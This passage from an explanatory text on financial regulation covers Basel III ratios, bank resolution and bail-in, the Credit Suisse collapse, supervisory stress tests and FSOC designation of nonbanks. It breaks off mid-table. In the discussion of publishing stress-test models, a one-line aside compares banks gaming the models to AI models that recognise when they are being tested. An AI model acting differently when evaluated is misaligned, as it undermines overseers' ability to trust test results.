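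The net stable funding ratio divides the funding a bank can expect to keep over a full year by the funding its assets require, and it must also be at least 100%. Equity and long-term bonds count in full as stable funding, while overnight loans from other financial firms don't count at all. A bank could therefore hold enough Treasury bonds to pass the 30-day test and still fail this one if it funded long-term loans with overnight borrowing.

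### Bank capital before and after

From 2011 to 2021, the average CET1 ratio in the Basel Committee's sample of large banks rose from about 7% to about 13%, and the average leverage ratio rose from about 3.5% to about 6.5%. Most of the increase came from new capital. Few banks relied mainly on shrinking to raise their ratios, which Hanson and colleagues had worried about.

How much of the improvement Basel III caused is harder to say. The Basel Committee compared banks that started with low ratios, and so had more to do, with banks that started with high ones. A bank whose CET1 ratio was one percentage point lower than another's when its country announced the rules raised that ratio by an extra 0.18 points over the next five years. This is a small part of a six-point rise. The comparison can't detect any effect the reforms had on all banks equally, so it may well understate their overall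 effect. But weak banks might have caught up somewhat without new rules, and the same test found no lasting catch-up in the leverage ratio.

A rough calculation suggests that the surcharge adds only modestly to a bank's costs, although bankers usually object that capital is expensive and that customers will pay for it. Suppose shareholders expect to earn six percentage points a year more than the bank's lenders. Meeting the $10 billion surcharge in the example by replacing debt with equity then costs the bank $600 million a year, or 0.06% of its $1 trillion in assets. This estimate is probably too high, because a bank with more equity is safer, so both lenders and shareholders should accept a lower return.

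The Committee's evidence fits this. The costs of debt and equity fell for banks that complied with Basel III, and fell more for those that had started with less capital. The Committee found some indication, but no robust evidence, that banks with low initial capital ratios increased their lending more slowly, and total bank lending grew in most countries. However, the Committee was evaluating its own rules, and its results come mostly from 2011 to 2019, when interest rates were low and the economy was fairly stable. The evaluation also leaves out indirect effects, such as whether banks became less willing to act as dealers in bond markets, which mattered in 2020.

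### When the buffers run out

The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers spread panic, while the rescue of AIG exposed taxpayers to its losses. Resolution is meant to avoid both outcomes by having the authorities keep the essential parts of a failing firm running while its shareholders and creditors bear the losses. In 2011, the G20 endorsed an international standard for resolution drawn up by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities in different countries.

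The Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks to write living wills, which are plans for how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly and without wider damage. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) both find a bank's plan not credible, they can impose stricter requirements on the bank and eventually make it sell parts of its business.

The other provision, the orderly liquidation authority, is for cases where bankruptcy would seriously threaten financial stability. The FDIC has long been able to take over failing banks that hold insured deposits, but not their parent companies or firms such as Lehman and AIG. Now the Treasury secretary can place such a firm under FDIC control, after consulting the president and on the recommendation of the Federal Reserve and, in most cases, the FDIC. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the firm operating,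 and must recover the money from the firm's assets or from a levy on other large financial companies. No firm has yet gone through this procedure.

Resolution only works if some creditors can take losses without starting a run. G-SIBs must therefore have enough total loss-absorbing capacity, which is capital plus suitable long-term debt, to equal at least 18% of risk-weighted assets and 6.75% of exposures. For the $1 trillion bank, the minimums are $90 billion and $67.5 billion, so it needs $90 billion. If it meets $40 billion of this with the capital for its basic 8% minimum (6% of tier 1 and 2% of lower-quality capital), it has to issue $50 billion of long-term bonds for the rest.

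In a bail-in, the authorities write off the old shares and convert such bonds into new shares. Suppose the bank has capital of $52.5 billion and loses $50 billion. If the authorities convert the $50 billion of bonds, capital returns to $52.5 billion, the bondholders own the bank, and nobody has had to sell assets in a falling market. The usual plan for an international group, called a single point of entry, is to do this only at the parent company, under its home country's authority, so that subsidiaries abroad can open as normal the next day.

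A bail-in, however, only converts one claim on the bank into another, so it raises no cash to pay depositors who withdraw their money. Paying them requires a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends when nobody else will. The classic advice, from the journalist Walter Bagehot in 1873, is to lend freely to sound borrowers against good collateral at a high rate of interest. In a crisis it is often hard to tell whether a borrower is sound, and a bank may frighten its customers by asking for help. After the AIG rescue, Dodd-Frank barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency powers to save a single firm, but still allowed lending programmes open to many firms.

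### March 2020

The pandemic was the first worldwide shock to the new system. As economies shut down in March 2020, investors rushed to sell even their safest and most liquid assets. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), quoted in The DESK, a trade publication for bond traders, described a "dash for cash" in which nonbanks were especially prominent. Some nonbanks needed to repay investors, and others had to unwind leveraged positions. According to the FSB's *Holistic review of the March market turmoil* (2020), some investors in open-ended funds, which allow withdrawals at short notice, may have had an incentive to get out before others did, as in a bank run.

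The Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of government bonds and set up lending programmes for money market funds, commercial paper and corporate bonds. The FSB concluded that the stress would have been much worse without central bank support, according to BloombergQuint's *Shadow lenders poised to get tougher rules in global crackdown*.

The Basel Committee thinks that the banks were much better placed to absorb the shock than in 2008, when they made the crisis worse, and that their capital and liquidity helped governments to keep the economy going. The opposing view is that the shock never really tested the buffers, because public money reached borrowers before their losses could reach the banks. In its *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards*, the Committee largely concedes this, saying that it is difficult to separate the effects of its reforms from those of the public support.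 On this evidence, the banks didn't cause or worsen the panic, an improvement on 2008, but it is unknown whether they would have survived a deep recession without help.

There were also signs that buffers don't work quite as intended. Banks with more capital above their requirements appeared to lend more, which suggests that banks closer to their requirements limited their lending instead of using their buffers. The leverage ratio had a small effect on how much dealers in some countries were willing to trade. Under this rule, a dealer that buys Treasury bonds from a panicking fund needs more capital, even though the bonds are very safe. From April 2020, the Federal Reserve temporarily excluded Treasuries and bank reserves from the calculation.

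The larger problem was that most of the new rules applied to banks, while much of the selling came from other firms. In *The Financial Stability Board's roadmap for addressing NBFI vulnerabilities*, a speech he gave as chair of the FSB, Quarles said that understanding the weaknesses of banks was not enough. The problem was not new, since money market funds had needed emergency support in 2008 as well.

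### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse was a G-SIB, and regulators had spent a decade preparing for the failure of a bank like it. It had been in trouble for years. According to the Swiss Parliament's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the bank lost CHF 32.3 billion from 2012 to 2022 and paid CHF 31.7 billion in variable compensation over the same period. It also paid more than CHF 11 billion in fines, settlements and damages.

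In early October 2022, rumours on social media set off a run on Credit Suisse. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that the bank had CHF 230 billion of high-quality liquid assets and a liquidity coverage ratio of 180% in September. Those figures imply that the official stress scenario assumed it would lose about CHF 128 billion in 30 days, or just over CHF 4 billion a day. On the worst days, clients and counterparties withdrew CHF 12 to 15 billion. The bank got through October without borrowing from the central bank because it held much more liquidity than the minimum. In effect, the buffer gave everyone involved about five more months.

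The capital figures were less helpful. In 2017 the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, let the group's parent bank calculate its capital as though a coming change in accounting rules for its stakes in subsidiaries didn't apply. FINMA expected this "regulatory filter" to add about CHF 8 billion to the parent's reported capital, but it added CHF 15.3 billion when the bank first used it, at the end of 2019. Without the filter, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum. The parliamentary inquiry found that the filter was lawful but obscured the parent's true position, so the bank didn't have to raise capital when this would have been easier.

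The run on Credit Suisse resumed on 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the US, when a large shareholder said it would invest no more. By 19 March, FINMA considered Credit Suisse no longer viable because it lacked cash, although the group still met its capital requirements. Bear Stearns had been in a similar position in 2008.

FINMA had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse that would have wiped out the shareholders, converted all the bail-in bonds into shares and appointed new managers. The bank would have reopened on Monday with a CET1 ratio of about 44%, more than three times the international average. The foreign authorities had seen the documents and said they were ready to support the plan. According to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023), FINMA had given the bank full marks for resolution planning only months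 before.

The Swiss authorities chose a takeover by UBS instead. The government issued an emergency decree that denied both banks' shareholders a vote. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion. UBS agreed to bear the first CHF 5 billion of losses on a set of unwanted assets, and the government guaranteed the next CHF 9 billion. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off AT1 bonds with a face value of about CHF 16 billion.

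Those bondholders were furious, because creditors should normally be paid before shareholders, and many appealed. FINMA's head of resolution replied, in The Swiss Times' *FINMA wants new instruments after CS crisis*, that the bonds had paid 9% in good times because they carried a risk of total loss in a crisis. The holders of the bank's other bail-in bonds lost nothing, although they had also lent on the understanding that they might have to bear losses if the bank failed.

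The authorities set aside a plan that had taken years to prepare because they doubted that clients would trust Credit Suisse on its own, however much capital it had. They also worried about how markets would react to the conversion of more than CHF 50 billion of bonds and capital instruments, and about the legal mechanics of doing it across borders. A merger with a stronger bank gave clients an immediate reason to stay.

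The Financial Stability Board argues that the episode shows that the resolution framework is sound, because the Swiss authorities had an alternative they could have carried out. They did have one, and it may have strengthened their position in the negotiations. But they had months to prepare, a finished plan and cooperative foreign colleagues, and they still preferred a merger. It is hard to imagine many cases in which a bail-in of a giant bank would look more attractive. FINMA says it would have gone ahead with the bail-in if the merger talks had failed, but parliamentary investigators couldn't establish what the government would have done and think the authorities had not agreed on a Plan B.

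Critics who say the public rescue had returned can point to the sums involved. The government and the Swiss National Bank made CHF 257 billion available, of which Credit Suisse drew CHF 168 billion as loans. Taxpayers lost nothing. Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loan by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August after paying CHF 40 million for it. But nobody could have been sure of that outcome in March, so the public carried the risk.

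A bail-in would not have avoided all of this support, because the prepared plan also included a CHF 100 billion loan facility with a government guarantee. Switzerland had to create that facility by emergency decree. The FSB had recommended a permanent public backstop in 2016, but the Swiss government was slow to act, and a bill to create one was still before parliament at the end of 2024. The central bank's ordinary emergency lending was too small because Credit Suisse had not prepared enough acceptable collateral, and the central bank had no power to require more. Credit Suisse had also decided against asking for such loans three times in late 2022, partly because it feared how the news would look.

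The takeover calmed the markets, and the parliamentary inquiry considers it appropriate in the circumstances. It also left Switzerland with a single G-SIB, UBS, which is very large compared with the country's economy. If UBS fails, there will be no other big Swiss bank to take it over.

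## Stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose, and how much capital it would have left, in a severe hypothetical scenario. Ordinary capital ratios describe the bank as it is today. Bear Stearns and Credit Suisse both met their capital requirements until the weekend they collapsed, so supervisors also want to know how much capital a bank would have left after a couple of bad years.

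### How a supervisory test works

The US test begins with a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock and the default of their largest trading partner.

Models then estimate each bank's losses in the scenario. A simple loan model multiplies the amount owed by the probability of default and by the share the bank loses after a default. For example, if borrowers default on a fifth of a bank's $100 billion in credit card loans and the bank loses 80% of what they owe, the loss is $16 billion. Other models project the bank's revenue, because it still earns interest and fees during a recession, and that income absorbs losses before capital does.

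Adding revenue and subtracting losses each quarter shows how the bank's capital changes over the scenario. Suppose the $1 trillion bank from the previous section, which has risk-weighted assets of $500 billion, starts with CET1 capital of $60 billion, or 12% of those assets. If it loses $40 billion and earns $25 billion by the worst point of the scenario, it has $45 billion left, or 9%. (This ignores taxes and any change in risk-weighted assets.) The lowest point matters more than the end because a bank may fail before it can recover.

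The supervisor compares the low point with a pass mark, which for CET1 in the US is the 4.5% minimum. It responds to a weak result, for example by limiting dividends or raising the bank's capital requirement. Finally, it publishes results for each bank by name, so investors and depositors can react too.

### The US test of 2009

In early 2009, investors did not know which large US banks could survive the recession. Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time, describes the first stress test as an ad hoc measure to restore their confidence (*Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, 2025). The test covered the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

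The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explains how the 2009 stress test worked. Each bank estimated its own losses for 2009 and 2010, guided by ranges of loss rates from supervisors, such as 21% to 28% for subprime mortgages. Supervisors then checked the estimates against detailed data on the bank's loans and against their own benchmarks. To pass, a bank had to finish 2010 with tier 1 capital above 6% of risk-weighted assets and common equity above 4%.

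Retail Banker International gives the adverse scenario for 2009 as a 3.3% fall in GDP, unemployment of 8.9% and a 22% fall in house prices. Actual unemployment was worse, averaging 9.3% that year. But the loss estimates were harsh, with the banks losing 9.1% of their loans in two years, more than US commercial banks had lost in the worst years of the 1930s.

| The 19 banks together | $ billion |
|---|---|
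| Common equity at the end of 2008 | 412.5 |
| Projected losses | −599.2 |
| Losses already recognised in mergers | +64.3 |
| Projected revenue, less additions to loan reserves | +362.9 |
| Common equity left at the end of 2010 | 240.5 |

The last line is simple subtraction and leaves out taxes and dividends, but it roughly shows the problem. The banks had plenty of capital on paper, but too little of it was common equity. Common equity of $240.5 billion would be about 3.1% of risk-weighted assets, below the 4% mark, while total tier 1 capital would still be about 8.5%.

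On this arithmetic, the 19 banks together would miss the 4% mark by only about $72 billion. The official shortfall was $185 billion, because ten of the banks were short and the others' surpluses couldn't be used to cover them. By the time the results came out in May, asset sales, conversions of other capital into common equity and better-than-expected earnings had already reduced the gap to $74.6 billion. The ten banks had a month to write a plan for covering the rest and until early November to carry it out.

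Supervisors normally keep bank examination findings secret. For the 2009 stress tests, they published the methods in April and each bank's results two weeks later, hoping that clear figures would reduce the panic. It helped that investors had little reason to suspect the figures flattered the banks, since the Federal Reserve thought its estimates were near the middle of the range of other analysts' estimates.

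But telling the public that a bank is billions of dollars short of capital could easily start a run on it. The Treasury had promised to supply the capital if private investors would not, and Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, consider this promise critical to the test's success. Because of it, a bank that fell short risked diluting its shareholders' stake rather than going bankrupt.

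Economists have tried to measure what the published figures added by using event studies. These compare a share's price movement around an announcement with the movement predicted from the wider market. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares did worse at banks with larger shortfalls than expected. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) found unusually large price movements and heavy trading around the later annual results as well. This is good evidence that the tests gave investors new information, but it can't separate the calming effect of the numbers from that of the Treasury's promise, because both arrived together.

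### The stress capital buffer

The Federal Reserve made the exercise annual, and the Dodd-Frank Act required tests for banks with more than $50 billion of assets. In the early years a bank had to show that its common equity would stay above 5% of risk-weighted assets for nine quarters while it paid its planned dividends. If it couldn't, the Federal Reserve could block the payouts.

Since 2020 the result has fed directly into each bank's capital requirement, through the stress capital buffer:

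buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Dividends here are a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. The example bank's CET1 ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in the test. If it plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 12% − 9% + 0.5% = 3.5%, or $17.5 billion. With the 4.5% minimum and a 2% G-SIB surcharge, it needs a CET1 ratio of 10% to pay dividends without restriction. If its ratio fell only to 10.5%, the formula would give 2%, so the buffer would be set at the 2.5% floor.

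Stress tests now lead to higher capital requirements for riskier banks instead of a dramatic pass or fail. The requirement depends on how far a bank's capital ratio falls in the test, regardless of its starting level.

The floor applies quite often. In the 2026 test, which all 32 banks passed, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected loan losses of $708 billion but a fall of only 1.6 percentage points in the banks' combined capital ratio. A bank with that fall and dividends of 0.5% would get 2.1% from the formula, which is below the floor, so a somewhat worse or better result would not change its capital requirement.

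### Tests that missed the danger

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies created by the US government to buy and guarantee home loans. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO spent almost a decade building the test. When it took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company that met the standard had effectively no risk of insolvency. Both companies reported capital well above the requirement in every quarter until the government took them over in September 2008. They eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

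Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its default model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times what the model predicted. The scenario was also mild, because it copied house prices in the region around Texas from 1984 to 1993. Prices rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are at increasing risk of default, and then fell 11% from their peak, compared with a national fall of nearly 18% after 2006.

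Frame and colleagues then reran the test with better inputs, to see when the projected losses would have exceeded the separate legal minimum of 0.45% of guaranteed loans:

| Default model | House prices in the scenario | Losses exceed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated each quarter | OFHEO's | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | OFHEO's | Second quarter of 2007 |
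| Re-estimated, with more variables | Actual path after 2006 | Third quarter of 2006 |

The warning in the first row came too late to be useful, because the companies failed in the same quarter. Routine maintenance of the model would have produced a warning three quarters earlier, and adding variables and using a harsher scenario would have moved it forward by more than another year. The last row relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew the path that house prices would take, but re-estimating the model didn't require that knowledge.

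Even the improved test covered only loans already on the books, whereas the loans that contributed most to the companies' failure were made in 2007 and 2008. A timely warning would also have been hard to act on, because forcing both companies to raise capital or shrink in 2007 could have tightened mortgage credit and made the slump worse.

European supervisors were embarrassed more publicly. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and found that seven were short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. In November the Irish government had to accept an international rescue, mainly because of the cost of its banks, and the following March the Irish central bank found that four of them needed another €24 billion. One weakness of the European test was that it counted losses on government bonds only if banks held them for trading, so it left out most of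 the bonds that worried investors. Europe also had no equivalent of the US Treasury's promise to cover shortfalls. Without one, finding a large shortfall may cause the crisis that the test is supposed to prevent, so everyone involved has a reason to find a small one.

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the next European stress test in July 2011 with a projected capital ratio of 10.4%, more than double the 5% required. In October the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it. Dexia had funded long-term bonds and loans with short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing. A better estimate of its capital would not have helped much, because the test did not assess whether the bank could survive a run.

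In the years before 2023, the severe scenarios in US stress tests assumed that interest rates would fall or stay low. This was reasonable for a recession, when central banks normally cut rates. But between March 2022 and February 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to above 4.5% to fight inflation, and long-term bonds lost much of their value. A scenario of falling rates makes a bank with many such bonds look stronger, because the bonds rise in price. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was not yet subject to the test, but such a scenario would have missed its main weakness anyway. The 2026 scenario still assumes that rates fall, though by less than in the 2025 scenario.

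### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank or its supervisor assumes that the bank has failed and looks for events that could have caused the failure. British regulators have required banks to run these tests since 2010.

The example bank has CET1 of $60 billion and reaches the 4.5% minimum at $22.5 billion, so it fails if it loses $37.5 billion more than it earns. Suppose it owns $150 billion of bonds that lose about 6% of their value, or $9 billion, for each percentage point that interest rates rise. A rise of just over four points would be enough to make the bank fail, as would a rise of two points combined with $19.5 billion of losses on loans. Accounting rules may let the bank ignore the loss on bonds it intends to keep, but a run could force it to sell them. Someone who looks at what the bank owns can find this problem without having thought of a rate rise in advance.

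The drawback is that a large bank can fail in a great many ways. Someone must still decide which are plausible enough to worry about, and managers tend to find their own bank's failure implausible. The method also produces a list of weaknesses rather than a single number, so its results are hard to turn into a capital requirement that applies equally to every bank.

### Should banks see the models?

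For years the Federal Reserve described its models in general terms but did not publish them in full. Banks disliked this because they could not reproduce the calculation of their stress capital buffer or point out mistakes in it. For the example bank, a change of one percentage point in the buffer amounts to $5 billion of capital. The test results also varied a good deal from year to year.

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would revise the test, and groups representing the large banks sued it the same month. They complained that opaque models had produced volatile and sometimes unjust results (Hintze, 2026). They argued in the suit that capital requirements are rules, and that a US agency must normally let the public comment on a rule before imposing it. Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, largely agrees with the banks. In FindKnowDo's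 *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, she regrets that the Federal Reserve acted only when a lawsuit had become inevitable.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models and asked for comments, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. It also froze the stress capital buffers until 2027, so the 2026 results did not affect any bank's requirement. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models.

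From 2028 the buffer will also depend on the average of a bank's last two results. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly movement in requirements by about half, with no material effect on total required capital. The first estimate fits the arithmetic of averaging. Consecutive averages share a result, so the average moves by only half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If results vary at random, that halves the typical movement. But if a bank has become riskier, its requirement will take two years to fully reflect the change.

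Bowman argues that outsiders will find errors in the models and that banks can plan better when they understand their requirements. There is also an argument from fairness, which would hold even if the models never improved.

The lone vote against came from Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he warned of an "ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort". One of his worries is that banks will shape themselves to the models. Suppose a published model assumes that all loans on apartment buildings lose 6% in the scenario, and a bank knows that one kind loses 10% and pays more interest. It can replace $20 billion of average loans with the riskier kind. The projected loss stays at $1.2 billion while the true figure rises to $2 billion. Every other bank can read the same document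 and buy the same loans. (AI models that recognise when someone is testing them raise a similar problem.)

The timetable offers only limited protection against banks adjusting their balance sheets to suit the test. The Federal Reserve proposed the 2026 scenario in late October 2025, and the test started from balance sheets at the end of December. In two months, banks can sell some securities but can hardly rebuild a loan book. However, the models will stay much the same from year to year, so banks have time to adapt to them.

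Barr also expects the duty to consult to make the test stagnate. OFHEO's stress test for Fannie and Freddie provides evidence for this. The law required OFHEO to disclose its model fully, and it published every parameter, so any material change would have meant a cumbersome public procedure. Frame and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason OFHEO never updated the model. Publishing the model also didn't lead outsiders to correct its mistakes. They could read the equations but couldn't easily check the results, because Fannie and Freddie did not release data on individual loans. Barr sees the frozen buffers as an early sign of the same stagnation. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he objected that the requirements would rest on outdated figures when a new test was available.

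The evidence seems stronger for the risk of stagnation than for gaming, which nobody can measure until banks have had the published models for a few years. A yearly round of comments may keep the Federal Reserve's models more up to date than OFHEO's were, if the Fed is willing to make changes that banks oppose.

Some critics would avoid the dilemma by no longer using the test to set capital requirements. American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks* reports that Barr prefers this to the changes the Federal Reserve was considering. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese report on the September vote, says that Christopher Appel of the think tank Better Markets similarly wants a flexible test that supervisors use to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Supervisors could then change scenarios freely and keep some secret. But they would have to persuade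 profitable banks to hold more capital without a formula to point to, which is hardest during a boom.

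## The Financial Stability Oversight Council and the designation of important firms

Capital rules and stress tests apply mainly to banks, but much of the trouble in 2008 and March 2020 came from other firms. Before 2010, the US had a separate regulator for almost every kind of financial firm, but none was responsible for assessing risks across the whole system. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw the big investment banks, state officials oversaw insurance companies, and a small savings-bank agency oversaw AIG's parent company.

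The Dodd-Frank Act created a committee, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), to identify and respond to risks to US financial stability, including risks from outside finance. Congress also wanted it to end the expectation that the government will rescue large firms. The Treasury secretary chairs the Council. The other nine voting members are the heads of the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the SEC and five other federal agencies, plus an independent insurance expert whom the president appoints. Five more members, three of them state regulators, can speak but not vote.

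The Act also created the Office of Financial Research, a part of the Treasury that collects data for the Council and can subpoena firms that refuse to supply it. In 2008 nobody could measure the part of the repo market in which firms deal directly with one another. The Office began to fill that gap in 2024, when it adopted a rule requiring daily reports on these transactions.

Most of the Council's powers amount to studying, coordinating and recommending. The main exception is designation, which places a nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision. (It can also designate clearing houses and similar firms that settle trades for everyone else, and it did this with eight of them in 2012.)

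### How a designation works

The Council can designate a company that meets either of two legal tests. The first is whether "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The second is whether the nature, size or concentration of the company's activities, or their links with other firms, could threaten that stability even if the company is healthy.

The Council then has to work out how the harm would spread. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, new guidance it proposed in March 2026, describes several channels. The company's lenders and trading partners might lose money, as the banks that had bought cover from AIG would have. The company might have to sell its assets in a fire sale, or stop providing a critical service that no other firm could quickly take over at a similar price. The Council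 also lists contagion, in which investors abandon firms that merely resemble the one in trouble.

In the four cases it has completed, the Council began with a numerical screen. A company with at least $50 billion of assets received a closer look if it also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt or leverage of 15. The Council dropped this screen in 2019, and a case now goes through these steps:

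1. **Preliminary evaluation.** The Council studies the company using public information and data from its existing regulators. It must warn the company at least 60 days before voting on whether to go further.
2. **In-depth evaluation.** The company receives a notice that it is under consideration. The Office of Financial Research asks it for confidential details, such as its funding terms and its exposures to particular trading partners.
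3. **Proposed designation.** Two-thirds of the serving voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary. The Council sends the company a written explanation.
4. **Hearing.** The company can contest the proposal in private.
5. **Final vote.** The same majority must agree again. The company can then ask a federal court to overturn the decision.
6. **Annual review.** The Council must reconsider each designation at least once a year and lift it if the company no longer meets either test.

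A designation takes seven votes when all ten voting members are in office, and the Treasury secretary can block it alone. The Council doesn't reveal which companies it is reviewing unless they announce the review themselves, because the news could frighten their lenders.

A designated company becomes subject to Federal Reserve examinations and to rules on matters such as capital, liquidity, stress tests and living wills. The Federal Reserve has to tailor these rules to the company and writes them only after the designation. It proposed special standards for insurers in 2016 but had not adopted any by the time the last designated insurer was released. Designation therefore brought these insurers closer supervision, but never the additional capital requirement that people usually associate with regulating a firm like a bank.

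### AIG, GE Capital and Prudential

| Company | Designated | Released | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

The designation of GE Capital, the finance arm of the manufacturer General Electric, came closest to working as Congress intended. GE Capital had been one of the largest issuers of commercial paper and had needed federal support in 2008. In April 2015, General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time the Council lifted the designation in 2016, GE Capital's assets had fallen by more than half, and it relied much less on short-term funding and no longer owned a US bank. Designation probably contributed to these changes by making the business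 more expensive to run. But General Electric's shareholders had worried about the business since the crisis and might have pushed for the sale anyway.

AIG was also far smaller when the Council voted six to three in 2017 to release it from designation. Its assets had fallen from about $1 trillion before the crisis to roughly half that. Most of the decline came before designation, though, because AIG had to sell businesses to repay its rescue.

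Prudential, a large life insurer, contested its designation at a hearing and lost by seven votes to two. The Council feared that if Prudential got into trouble, many customers would cash in their policies at once and force it to sell assets. Roy Woodall, the Council's insurance expert, thought the Council misunderstood the business. Customers who surrender a life policy often pay a penalty and lose their cover, and state regulators can suspend withdrawals, so a run on a life insurer should be slower than a run on a bank.

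The Council ended Prudential's designation in 2018, although the firm had grown since 2013. The main changes were in the Council's analysis, which now gave more weight to these obstacles to a run, and its membership, which had turned over with the new administration. The legal scholar Jeremy Kress called the decision unwise and illegal. The 2013 decision may have been the mistake, but it is awkward for any system of regulation if a firm can lose its designation as important after growing larger.

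No nonbank has been under designation since. The *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by CIGFO, a group of inspectors general, found that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had selected no company for designation and that other committees were watching for risks. The inspectors accepted this explanation and suggested changing the charter.

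### MetLife in court

MetLife, then the largest US life insurer, sued in January 2015, and Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded its designation on 30 March 2016. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed;' Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports that she found the decision "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without adequate reasons.

The judge's first objection concerned the likelihood that MetLife would fall into distress. In its 2012 guidance, the Council said it would use size, links with other firms and the lack of substitutes to judge how much damage a company's distress could do. It would use leverage, reliance on short-term funding and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. For MetLife, the Council assumed that the company was already in distress and used both groups of factors to judge the damage.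 The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) accepts that an agency may change its interpretation if it explains why, but the Council gave no explanation and denied that anything had changed.

The judge also thought that the Council had not shown that the damage would be severe enough. The 2012 guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to significantly harm the wider economy. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2016), the court faulted the Council for never trying to quantify the harm. The Council had described who was exposed to MetLife without estimating how much they would lose or whether they could bear the loss.

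The judge also objected that the Council had ignored the cost to MetLife. The Council argued that the law required it to consider factors related to risk, and that the expense of regulation wasn't one. The judge relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a case from the previous year in which the Supreme Court struck down an environmental rule because the agency had refused to consider its cost. According to the law firm Dechert, she reasoned that a regulator that doesn't know the cost of a measure can't know whether it does more harm than good. She added that heavy costs could make MetLife more likely to get into trouble.

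Jacob Lew, then Treasury secretary and the Council's chair, complained that the court had "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted" (quoted in JD Supra, 2016). The Act's test is whether a company's distress *could* threaten the system, which most naturally means assuming the distress and working out its effects. In its appeal, FSOC (2016) argued that Congress had written the law this way because financial crises are inherently uncertain, and that the 2012 guidance had never committed it to estimating a likelihood or specific losses.

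Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, defended the judge in The Washington Times (2016). He argued that the Council had imposed the requirement on itself, and that nobody could predict what agencies would do if they could ignore their own rules.

Scott seems to be right on the narrow legal point, since a company that read the 2012 guidance would reasonably have expected the Council to ask how vulnerable it was. But Lew has the better argument about what the rule should be. In 2006, an honest estimate of AIG's chance of failure would have been tiny, because AIG had a very high credit rating and thought it was unlikely to have to pay out on its swaps. A regulator that had to show that distress was likely would have passed over the company that most needed watching. The court's demand for an estimate of the damage from a failure is easier to defend, because the Council could have asked which banks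 depended on AIG without predicting whether AIG would fail.

The government appealed, but after the change of administration the two sides agreed to drop the case in January 2018, so no higher court settled the matter. In 2019 the Council wrote both of the judge's main demands into its guidance, although a single district court's ruling didn't require it to apply them to other companies.

### The guidance of 2019, 2023 and 2026

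The Council publishes guidance on how it will use its power, and each new administration since then has rewritten it.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
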